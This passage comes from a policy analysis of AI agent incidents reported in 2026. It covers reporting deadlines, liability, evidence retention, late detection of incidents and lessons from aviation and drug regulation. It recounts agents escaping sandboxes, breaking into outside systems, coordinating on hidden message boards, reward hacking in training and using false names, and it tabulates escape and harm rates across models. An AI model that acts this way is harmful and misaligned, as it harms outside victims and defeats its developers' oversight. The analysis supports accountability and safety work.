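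If the reporting deadline ran from the harmful act, companies would no longer benefit from not looking for harm. However, honest companies that discovered harm late would also miss the deadline. Under a 15-day deadline running from the act, OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal would have been due on 4 July, 39 days before the latest date on which it could have discovered the entry. A company that reported an incident it found after the deadline would prove its own violation, so the rule could encourage concealment.

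Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the incentive not to look can be. Suppose a search of old records costs *c*, and there is a probability *p* that the records contain a reportable incident, which the search would find. Reporting it then costs the company *r* in repairs, legal fees and lost customers. If the company does not search, an outsider exposes the incident with probability *q*, at a total cost to the company of *F*. Searching costs *c* + *pr* on average, and not searching costs *pqF*. Searching is therefore cheaper only if

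*F* > (*c* + *pr*) / (*pq*)

The table assumes a search costing $1 million and a 20% chance that there is something to find.

| Cost of reporting | Chance that an outsider exposes the incident | Searching is cheaper if exposure would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | $150 million |
| $5 million | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 million | 50% | $30 million |
| $5 million | 50% | $20 million |

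California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so in this example the fine alone would add almost no incentive to search. Halving the cost of honest reporting would add a little, and a higher chance that outsiders will discover the incident would add far more. This is a legal argument for the agent identifiers discussed earlier, which let a website's owner trace an intrusion to a developer.

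The model leaves out other reasons to search, such as preventing the same fault from recurring. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched although no law clearly required it. Information Age reports that in early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search around 50 petabytes of data. It also reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. But these searches began after Hugging Face had independently discovered an intrusion, so they are weak evidence of what developers do when nobody outside has noticed anything.

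### Counting what a company should have known

Regulators in other fields have narrowed this gap by treating a company as aware of what it would have known had it taken reasonable care. US rules on dangerous consumer products are unusually specific. A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that a product may be dangerously defective, though if it is unsure, it ordinarily has ten working days to investigate. The regulator presumes that information reaches the chief executive within five working days of reaching an employee who could appreciate its significance. It also treats the company as knowing whatever a reasonable investigation of complaints would have revealed.

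European data protection authorities have applied similar reasoning. In 2020 Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 over its handling of a software fault that had exposed some users' private posts. Staff at Twitter's US parent recognised on 3 January 2019 that the fault might be a personal data breach but did not follow the company's procedure. The Irish subsidiary responsible for the data heard of it only on 7 January and notified the regulator the next day. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January and had therefore missed the 72-hour deadline.

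A rule like this would matter a great deal in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where some OpenAI staff knew about the warning signs but the company's leaders did not. Axios notes that the same agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service. If OpenAI had counted as aware five working days after the 27 June alert, that would have been about 6 July, before the break-in. The company may have had nothing to report by then, because the alert concerned activity on its own network, but the rule would still have given it a strong reason to pass the information to its leaders.

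New York's law may allow more delay. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. Under the bill legislators passed in June, the period also began when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The June version is better because a developer can't extend the deadline by putting off its conclusion.

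But a rule about what a company should have known still depends on something alerting the company. A product maker receives complaints, and Twitter had a report from an outsider. In the Medicare case the only evidence was one transcript among billions of runs, so a regulator would have to specify how thoroughly a careful developer would search. Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. It does not say how often a provider must search or what share of harmful runs the search should catch. Like Article 73, it does not cover most internal agents.

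Even when some staff know about an incident, outsiders may struggle to establish when they learned of it. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI about reports that its agents had taken over an abandoned German website and used it for weeks to communicate. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, which does not fully answer an allegation about executives. The allegation is unproven, but it shows why protecting employees who report incidents matters more when the deadline depends on awareness, since without such a witness a regulator has only the company's own account of when it found out.

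OpenAI partly defended itself by saying that the rules were unclear. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation and deployment. That seems to describe the law correctly, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI waited for a news agency to publish the story before confirming it.

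### The dispute over notice in the Medicare case

OpenAI and the Australian government agreed that the company had told Services Australia too late, but they differed on what it should have done in the four weeks after it found the entry. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the government a full account. The company later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) quotes him calling the manner of the notice "unacceptable".

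Some reasons can justify waiting to report. A developer reviewing billions of runs will find many that look suspicious but turn out to be harmless, and an agency warned about each one would soon stop reading the warnings. Investigators may also need time to work out whose server an agent reached. Neither reason explains 29 days of silence about a case in which the agent had run commands on a server that clearly belonged to a government agency.

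OpenAI's notice and its later public statement conflicted on whether the agent had accessed credentials, so the wait did not produce a reliable account either. An early warning that listed this question as unresolved would have been more useful to the agency and no less accurate.

Existing laws favour speed over completeness in this kind of dispute. Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete report and finish it later, and the GDPR lets an organisation supply information in stages. In October, Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

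The next table applies several possible deadlines to the case, counting from 12 August. OpenAI had recorded the entry by that date at the latest, and it sent its notice on 10 September, Australian time.

| Deadline after awareness | Notice due | Compared with the actual notice |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days earlier |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 days earlier |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 days earlier |
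| 30 days | 11 September | 1 day later |

Australia allows organisations 30 days to assess suspected data breaches. A similar deadline would have changed nothing here, since OpenAI would have met it. A period that long makes sense for an organisation trying to work out whose data it has lost, but it is a poor model for warnings about a flaw that others could be using.

Deadlines also need a rule about whose receipt of the notice counts. The message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. If Australian law had required OpenAI to notify the government within 72 hours, an email to the same inbox might have met the deadline before anyone in authority learned of the breach. A law could avoid this by naming one recipient that is on duty at all hours and requiring it to pass the warning on. Information Age reports that the emails tabled in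 parliament also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so the government, like the company, evidently wanted to prepare a full account before speaking.

OpenAI also decided for itself which incidents were serious enough to disclose. Smalley and Greig report that the company considered the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare to be below its threshold because it "seemed consistent with public access". That may well be right, but the institute knows its own access rules better than OpenAI does. A law that leaves this judgement entirely to the developer will miss cases that the system's owner would have called a breach.

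### How long a victim has to sue

Reporting laws rarely provide compensation, so a victim usually has to bring a claim to get it. Legal systems set a limitation period for bringing claims. If the period started with the harmful act, it could end before the victim discovered the harm. Many systems therefore start it when the victim discovers the harm or reasonably should have, and add a final cut-off that applies even if nobody has discovered the harm. The cut-off protects defendants from claims so old that witnesses and documents are no longer available.

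The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

The claimant has three years to bring a claim, starting when they know, or reasonably should know, that they have suffered damage, that the product was defective, and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the maker placed the product on the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear and this prevented an earlier claim. A substantial modification of the product starts a new ten-year period, which matters for software that its maker keeps changing.

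Suppose a company releases a home assistant agent on 1 March 2027, and the agent corrupts a customer's family photographs on 1 June. Suppose also, for the table, that the company never substantially modifies the agent and that the customer learns all three facts on the same day.

| The customer finds out | Three years end | Last date to sue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2030 | 1 June 2030 |
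| 1 June 2031 | 1 June 2034 | 1 June 2034 |
| 1 June 2035 | 1 June 2038 | 1 March 2037, because of the ten-year cut-off |
| 1 April 2037 | 1 April 2040 | Already past |

The three years start only when the claimant can identify who is responsible, so an agent that hides its identity delays their start. The people whom AISI's agent deceived with false names could not have sued anybody until they learned who was running it, but the final cut-off would not be postponed.

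The directive would have helped almost none of the victims in the incidents of 2026. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property or data used for professional purposes. It also does not apply to a product that its maker has not put on the market or into service, which probably rules out agents in a developer's own tests. The European Commission proposed a companion law on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

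Organisations must therefore rely on contract, negligence or computer misuse law, and the time limits vary. In England, a business can generally sue for negligence within six years of the damage. If it could not have known about the damage at first, it has three years from when it could have known, subject to a cut-off 15 years after the negligent act. If the defendant deliberately concealed the relevant facts, the cut-off does not apply, and the period starts when the claimant discovers the concealment or reasonably could have. Under US federal law, a victim of computer intrusion has two years to sue, counted from the intrusion or from the discovery of the damage. But the claim generally requires intentional access, and it is unsettled whether a company intends an intrusion that its agent committed without being asked.

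The known delays in agent incidents, from a few days to eight months, are short compared with any of these periods. Few victims are likely to miss the deadline to sue, but many may no longer be able to get the evidence they need. Under the terms described earlier, a developer might delete the prompts after 30 days, and the EU's minimum retention period for high-risk systems is six months. A customer who finds corrupted photographs a year later would have three years to bring a claim, but the transcript that could prove it may no longer exist.

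### Proving a claim after the records have gone

A claimant has to connect the agent's action to the loss. In many cases this requires the developer's transcript, the affected system's log and the version of the model that acted. If each has a 60% chance of surviving until the claimant asks for it, and these chances are independent, the chance that all three survive is about 22%.

The model is the easiest of the three to overlook. Anthropic's researchers learned much about the malicious package incident by rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript. If a developer has deleted a retired model, nobody can repeat its behaviour or test whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the harm. Repairs can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later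 evaluation of the cause. Developers want to fix a dangerous agent immediately, so in practice they would need to keep an unaltered copy.

The revised directive gives claimants some help with these difficulties. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product violated mandatory safety requirements designed to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant can also gain a presumption by showing that a defect or its causal role is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

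These rules leave a gap when a company has deleted its transcripts on schedule. The duty to disclose covers evidence that the defendant still has, so a company with none left has arguably met it. The claimant would then have to rely on technical complexity and show by other means that a defect was likely. The agent's product manual and the claimant's own files might be enough if the agent deleted something in plain view, but they would help little if it had entered a wrong figure a year earlier.

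Courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence, which US lawyers call spoliation, but generally only if the party had a duty to keep it. In US courts, that duty begins when the party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If electronic records are lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, the federal rules allow a judge to take measures to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or deciding the case against the party.

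The duty to preserve evidence also applies to automatic deletion, as an antitrust case over Google's app store showed. Some Google employees' internal chats disappeared after 24 hours, and after the lawsuit had started, Google let employees decide whether to save them. In 2023 the court told the jury that it could infer that the missing chats were unfavourable to Google.

Late discovery can badly damage a claim because the evidence may be deleted before the victim knows of the harm. If a company deletes a transcript in July under its normal schedule and the victim discovers the harm in October, the company will usually have broken no rule. Penalties for destroying evidence deter a company from deleting records of an incident it knows about, but they give it no reason to keep records of incidents it has not found. A company worried about lawsuits may even prefer a short retention period.

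An early demand to preserve records can close part of this gap. On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 US states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion, asking it to keep 11 categories of material and warning that failure to do so could lead to sanctions for spoliation (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). One category covers any earlier incident in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a computer system. Read literally, this included the transcript of the Medicare entry, which OpenAI did not record as an incident until up to nine days later. A broad demand like this protects evidence of harm that nobody has recognised yet, but it also forces the company to keep a lot of irrelevant and private material.

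### Dividing responsibility between several parties

The developer of the model, the company that deployed the agent, the user who gave the instruction, and any contractor that built the environment may all have contributed to an agent's mistake. Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests that a partner company had built, and each company misunderstood whether the machines had internet access. A victim suing over that misunderstanding would need to know what the two companies had told each other, and each company would have a reason to blame the other.

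Legal systems differ in how much each defendant must pay when several are liable for the same harm. Under the Product Liability Directive, each liable party is responsible for the whole loss, so the victim can recover everything from one of them, which can then claim a share from the others. Australian law divides many claims for financial loss or property damage according to fault, and each defendant pays only its own share. Late discovery is therefore riskier for victims under the Australian system, because if a contractor has closed down by the time somebody discovers the harm, the victim bears that contractor's share.

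Delay can also be a fault separate from the original error. In the earlier example of an agent that sets a price too low, the shop loses $200 a day. Suppose a careful company would have noticed within a week, but the shop, which deployed the agent, took 54 days. It lost $1,400 in the first week and another $9,400 afterwards. A court could reasonably hold the developer responsible for the faulty model and still attribute most of the $9,400 to the shop for failing to check its own prices. To do so, the court would again need records, this time to establish when the developer and the shop could each have discovered the error.

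Victims may also be partly responsible. Courts in many countries reduce compensation when the claimant's carelessness contributed to the loss. Services Australia had left a flaw in its server that let anybody run commands on it, and the organisations that Anthropic's agents broke into had weak passwords. A court could well award less because of a weak password, even though the weakness does not entitle anyone to use it.

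The contract between a developer and its customer can change all of this. A customer that holds the transcripts under a zero-retention agreement also holds the best evidence of its own mistakes. An outsider harmed by the agent is not a party to that contract and may not know it exists.

### Official action so far

Australia has gone furthest, although it has not yet enacted everything it has announced. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a dedicated regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that independent checks of the most advanced models will also be compulsory. The government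 intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which advises the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. It is therefore unknown whether the deadline will run from when a developer becomes aware of an incident, and whether the law will require developers to search for incidents.

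Another recommendation is that the government explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses, which would make honest reporting less risky. These would be similar to Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use information that a company voluntarily gives to the cyber security authorities but don't make the company immune from prosecution or lawsuits. If the new protections applied only to companies that reported promptly, they would encourage companies to look for incidents without excusing those that kept quiet.

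The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This could matter more for late discovery than a reporting deadline, because a company that never checked what its agents were doing would struggle to show that it had taken such steps. The offence would also address an obstacle in current law. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person who intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised, and in the Medicare case there may have been no such person.

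Coker reports that after the breach became public, the government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Journalists asked Albanese whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, and whether the June entry would have violated the proposed law. He did not directly answer either question. The government has not published the review's findings, so its legal reasoning is unknown.

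U.S. officials have made allegations and demands but have not established that either company broke the law in these incidents. The 15 attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, such as those on consumer protection and data privacy, basing this on press reports and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published about the intrusion. They also told OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which compels them to provide information but is not a finding against them. CBS News reported that the commission was looking into possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. Later that month, the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

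## What late discovery does to learning from incidents

A developer can learn from an incident even if no law requires a report and nobody sues, by finding the cause and changing its models, tests or tools. Late discovery makes these lessons less useful. By then the developer may have replaced the model and trained others in the same way, and it has been judging its recent safety record without counting the undiscovered incidents.

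### When the model is already out of date

The break-in that Anthropic found in August 2026 had happened in January, in a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the finished model came out in February and included an alignment assessment, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model and judged that it generally presented its evidence clearly. According to METR's summary, the report claimed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The January break-in does not refute this claim, since the agent was recklessly pursuing its assigned task, but it was a serious real case that neither Anthropic nor METR could take into account.

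Anthropic could have learned from the January transcript at once. The agent had accidentally made its practice target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible, and tried to abort. A fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the abort command, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. It then found a way onto the internet, took over an outsider's machine with a password it found in a file, and read one person's personal information. An internal research model later used the same route to the internet in one of the other three incidents. If someone had read the transcript promptly, Anthropic could have closed that route before the later run. A wider check of the partner company's tests might have prevented all three.

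By August the transcript was less informative. Anthropic studied this incident in less depth than the others because it had found the incident more recently and had trained the older model on a considerably different mix of tasks.

Lessons from an old model can overstate or understate the risk from newer ones. Anthropic tested several models in simulated versions of such incidents. The table lists some of these models, roughly from oldest to newest.

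| Model | Runs with severe harm, hacking test | Runs with an attempt to leave a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A prediction of Mythos 5's behaviour in the hacking test based on Opus 4.6 would have been far too optimistic, but the same method would have been far too pessimistic about sandbox escapes by Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against taking the hacking rates literally because its automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour and because the models that did harm had correctly concluded that the setting was fake.

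### Training can reward what nobody has noticed

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. If an agent cheats and the grader doesn't notice, training strengthens the cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its stored training runs and found such cases. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the original, and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. It found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time, for which it was also rewarded.

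This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the research model that carried out most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed that increase.

When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July, it erased the agents' message board but did not undo their training. The agents that set up a new board on 8 July had trained while the old board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI thinks reinforcement during training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them, though it has not shown how much of the attack this explains.

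An example with invented figures shows why delay matters. Suppose an agent cheats in one of every 1,000 attempts, and training raises the odds of cheating by 10% a day. The agent cheats in about 0.2% of attempts after a week and about 15% after 54 days. The behaviour is hardest to find in the first week, when it would be easiest to correct.

Delay also lets the problem spread to other models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

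However, unnoticed misbehaviour does not always grow. Anthropic looked for mild forms of biased reasoning in the training of its own models, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, and for several other models it hardly changed. Whether a behaviour spreads probably depends on how often it earns a reward. In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat, and that version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models tested did so. The simulation was much easier than the real attack, but the result supports the idea that cheating learned on one kind of task can lead to hacking on another.

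Missing evidence can also lead to poor training decisions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when something legitimately blocks the way. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable and partly because there was little evidence that the extra tasks helped. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. Anthropic does not say when it chose between the versions, but customers could use the model by June, so the January transcript was probably already in storage at the time. That transcript showed an agent attacking outsiders after its task had become impossible, which might have strengthened the case for keeping the extra tasks.

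### Why recent counts are too low

A count of last month's incidents includes only those that people have already discovered. Under the exponential model used earlier for log retention, with a median delay of *m* days, the share known after *t* days is 1 − 2 to the power of −*t*/*m*. Dividing the known cases by that share gives an estimate of the true number:

estimated total = known cases / (1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*))

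For illustration, if the median detection delay were 54 days, which is only an upper limit on the delay in the Medicare case, about 32% of the incidents that happened 30 days ago would be known now. Eight known cases would then imply about 25 in total.

| Days since the incidents | Share expected to be known | Cases known if 25 happened | Estimated total if 8 are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 4 | 46 |
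| 30 | 32% | 8 | 25 |
| 60 | 54% | 13 | 15 |
| 90 | 69% | 17 | 12 |
| 180 | 90% | 23 | 9 |

The true number of incidents is the same in every row, but the known number, in the third column, falls from 23 for the oldest group to 4 for the newest. A developer looking at these uncorrected counts could easily be misled into concluding that its latest safety measures were working.

Epidemiologists correct for the same problem. During the AIDS epidemic, health authorities often received reports months after a diagnosis, so the latest figures were too low. *Adjustments for reporting delays and the prediction of occurred but not reported events* (Lawless, 1994) describes ways to estimate the delays from past reports and adjust recent counts. *Bayesian nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 outbreak in Germany, 2011* (Höhle and an der Heiden, 2014) uses a related method to estimate how many patients in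 that *E. coli* outbreak were already in hospital with a severe complication but missing from the national figures.

Epidemiologists can do this because they have many cases with both dates recorded. With only a handful of AI incidents, the estimated total depends heavily on the median delay we assume. Eight known cases after 30 days imply about 10 in total if the median is 14 days, but about 51 if it is 122. Even if the 54-day median were exactly right, chance alone would make any total from about 13 to 45 plausible.

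Estimating the median delay from known cases introduces another error, because the slowest discoveries have not happened yet. Suppose the true median is 122 days. Among incidents from 60 days ago, those already discovered would have a median delay of about 27 days. An analyst who used that figure as the true median would make far too small a correction.

The method also fails when no cases are known. On 22 July, Anthropic knew of none of its four break-ins, so the formula would have given an estimate of zero. The formula also depends on a steady rate of discovery, but a search that Anthropic began the next day found three of the four almost immediately. Finally, the formula estimates only the incidents that will eventually be discovered. If a quarter never are, perhaps because someone has deleted the records, the estimate of 25 should be about 33. For now, a developer would give a clearer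 picture by publishing its raw count, along with what it searched and when.

### How one disclosure leads to other discoveries

When one developer publishes an incident, others learn what to search for. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to begin its own search two days later. The earliest of the three incidents it found had gone unnoticed since April, but once staff knew what to look for, they found it in about a day.

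A delay at one company can prolong a delay at another. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' forbidden internet access around 26 May. If OpenAI had published a warning that day and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its April incident by 29 May, eight weeks earlier than it did.

Other organisations do not always react when an incident is announced. UK AISI began the runs in which its agents misbehaved on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, and still gave the agents open internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that two of the 19 actions against outsiders came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack. AISI published its own account on 4 August, a week after detecting the problem.

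The content of a disclosure also affects what others find. OpenAI had described agents escaping from a closed environment, so Anthropic searched for unexpected internet access. That search was little help in finding cases like the Philadelphia tip.

### Fast explanations and accurate ones

Anthropic published its first account of the three incidents on 30 July, six days after identifying them, and attributed them mainly to operational failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published 41 days later, replaced that explanation with one based on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

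One encouraging finding from July did not hold up. The newest of the three models had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When researchers reran that model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original result was probably luck.

Anthropic says its first analysis was weak because it wanted to disclose quickly. Publishing quickly was still the better choice, but Anthropic could have left open why the models acted as they did. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's understanding of the Hugging Face attack was also still changing while the outside investigators worked.

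Early detection makes this trade-off easier. If Anthropic had noticed its first April incident within a week, it could have spent six weeks analysing the transcript and still published by mid-June.

### What aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

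The US aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days of the event, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

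A similar arrangement could have helped at OpenAI, where some staff saw the message board in May but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. Confidential reports to an outside body would have given those staff another way to raise a concern. But someone has to notice a problem before they can report it. A pilot usually knows about a near miss within seconds, whereas nobody could have reported Anthropic's break-ins because nobody had read the transcripts.

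Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Using voluntary reports and the regulator's data, the National Transportation Safety Board found in its preliminary report that helicopters near the airport had set off at least one collision-avoidance alert a month in airliners between 2011 and 2024. Despite these alerts, helicopters were still using the route near the airport when the collision happened.

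### What drug regulators find after approval

Drug regulators face a problem like that of overseeing an AI agent whose harm looks ordinary. A doctor may recognize a patient's heart attack immediately without suspecting that a drug caused it. Regulators therefore collect reports of possible side effects after approving a drug and look for patterns across them.

Learning from incidents works fastest when the harm is rare and distinctive. The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in August 1998. By early July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Officials recommended suspending use of the vaccine that month.

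Common illnesses are harder to trace to a drug. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in September 2004, more than five years after approval, when a clinical trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) combined the earlier trials and concluded that the higher risk of heart attack was already evident by the end of 2000. As with the AI transcripts, much of the evidence existed years before anyone acted on it.

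Delays of several years are normal in discovering safety problems with medicines. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new medicines. About a third later led to a withdrawal, a serious new warning or a safety announcement, and the median time from approval to the first of these was 4.2 years. Most individual cases never reach the regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

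Regulators can still learn from incomplete reports by comparing proportions. Suppose 2% of reports about one agent (40 of 2,000) concern forms that nobody asked it to send, compared with 0.5% of reports about all other agents (50 of 10,000). That fourfold difference would justify an investigation. If the same fraction of cases is missing for every agent and every kind of harm, the ratio stays the same, so late discovery distorts this comparison less than it distorts raw counts. But publicity can distort the comparison by prompting people to report one kind of harm more than others. The method also needs thousands of reports that describe similar events in the same way, and no public collection of agent incidents comes close to that.

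### What AI incident records leave out

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on press coverage and public submissions, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects cases from news articles. An incident that only the AI's developer knows about will not appear in either. Developers can cover such incidents in their own reports, but each developer decides what to search and what to publish.

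The table compares how precisely several sources date an incident.

| Record | Date of the action | Date of detection |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One date for each incident | No separate field |
| OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack | Day | Day |
| Anthropic on its four break-ins | Month for two; not given for two | Day or following day for three; month for the fourth |
| AISI on its test agents | Range of four days | Day |
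| US drug side-effect reports | Day, if known | Dates the maker and the regulator received the report |
| NASA's aviation reports | Month, to protect the reporter | No separate field |

The AI Incident Database also links each incident to dated news reports, so a reader can calculate how long the incident took to become public. For the Medicare case, that would be about 97 days, but the figure would not show that OpenAI already knew for part of that time. Anthropic says when it identified its first three incidents, but it says when only the earliest happened, and gives only the month, April. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the exact delay for any of the three or tell whether Anthropic is detecting incidents faster.

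Anthropic's account is better than most aviation or drug data in that it gives the number of runs searched. Regulators often do not know how many flights or patients a set of voluntary reports came from, so they cannot turn the reports into a rate.

A separate field for detection would help only if everyone used it the same way. For the internet access of 26 May, OpenAI could enter late May, when a team noticed some of it; 27 June, when responders connected a security alert to the message board; or 19 July, when the alert that led to the full investigation arrived. The recorded delay could be anything from almost nothing to 54 days. A useful record would give both the date any employee first saw a sign of the problem and the date someone with the authority to stop the agents understood it.

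## Which agent risks need live checks and which can wait for review

A company that runs agents has to decide, for each kind of action, whether catching harm earlier justifies the cost of a live check and the interruptions to harmless work.

### Comparing the cost of a check with the loss it prevents

Suppose a company already reviews its transcripts and is considering a live check on one kind of action as well. The check pays for itself if

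*p* · *d* · Δ*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *b*

The left side is the average loss the check prevents per action. *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful actions that the check catches in time, and Δ*L* is the extra loss if the company finds the harm only at the later review. The right side is the average cost of the check per action. The check costs *c* to run, it wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless actions, and each wrong block costs *b*.

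Suppose an action is harmful once in 100,000 times. A live check catches 80% of harmful actions, costs 1 cent to run, and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode. If each wrong block costs $1, the check costs about 1.4 cents per action in total. When late discovery adds $10,000 to the loss, the check prevents an average loss of 8 cents per action, far more than it costs. When late discovery adds only $500, the check prevents just 0.4 cents, less than it costs. The check breaks even when late discovery adds $1,750, but that figure depends heavily on how often the action is harmful.

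| Chance that an action is harmful | The check pays if late discovery adds more than about |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $17.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $175 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,750 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $17,500 |

The extra loss depends partly on how often the company reviews its records. In the earlier example, a wrong price costs a shop $200 a day. A monthly review that catches every error finds it after 15 days on average, when the shop has lost $3,000. A weekly review finds it after 3.5 days on average, when the shop has lost $700. With the figures above, a live check is worth adding to the monthly review but not to the weekly one. Reviews can't undo the leak of a secret, however frequent they are, so Δ*L* is the whole loss in that case, provided the live check runs before the action.

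Repeat errors and losses to outsiders both count toward Δ*L*, though they are easy to leave out. If one caught error leads staff to repair a fault that many copies share, the saving includes all the repeats that the repair prevents. The false murder tip did almost no direct damage to Anthropic, so a company that counted only its own losses would have had little reason to check it.

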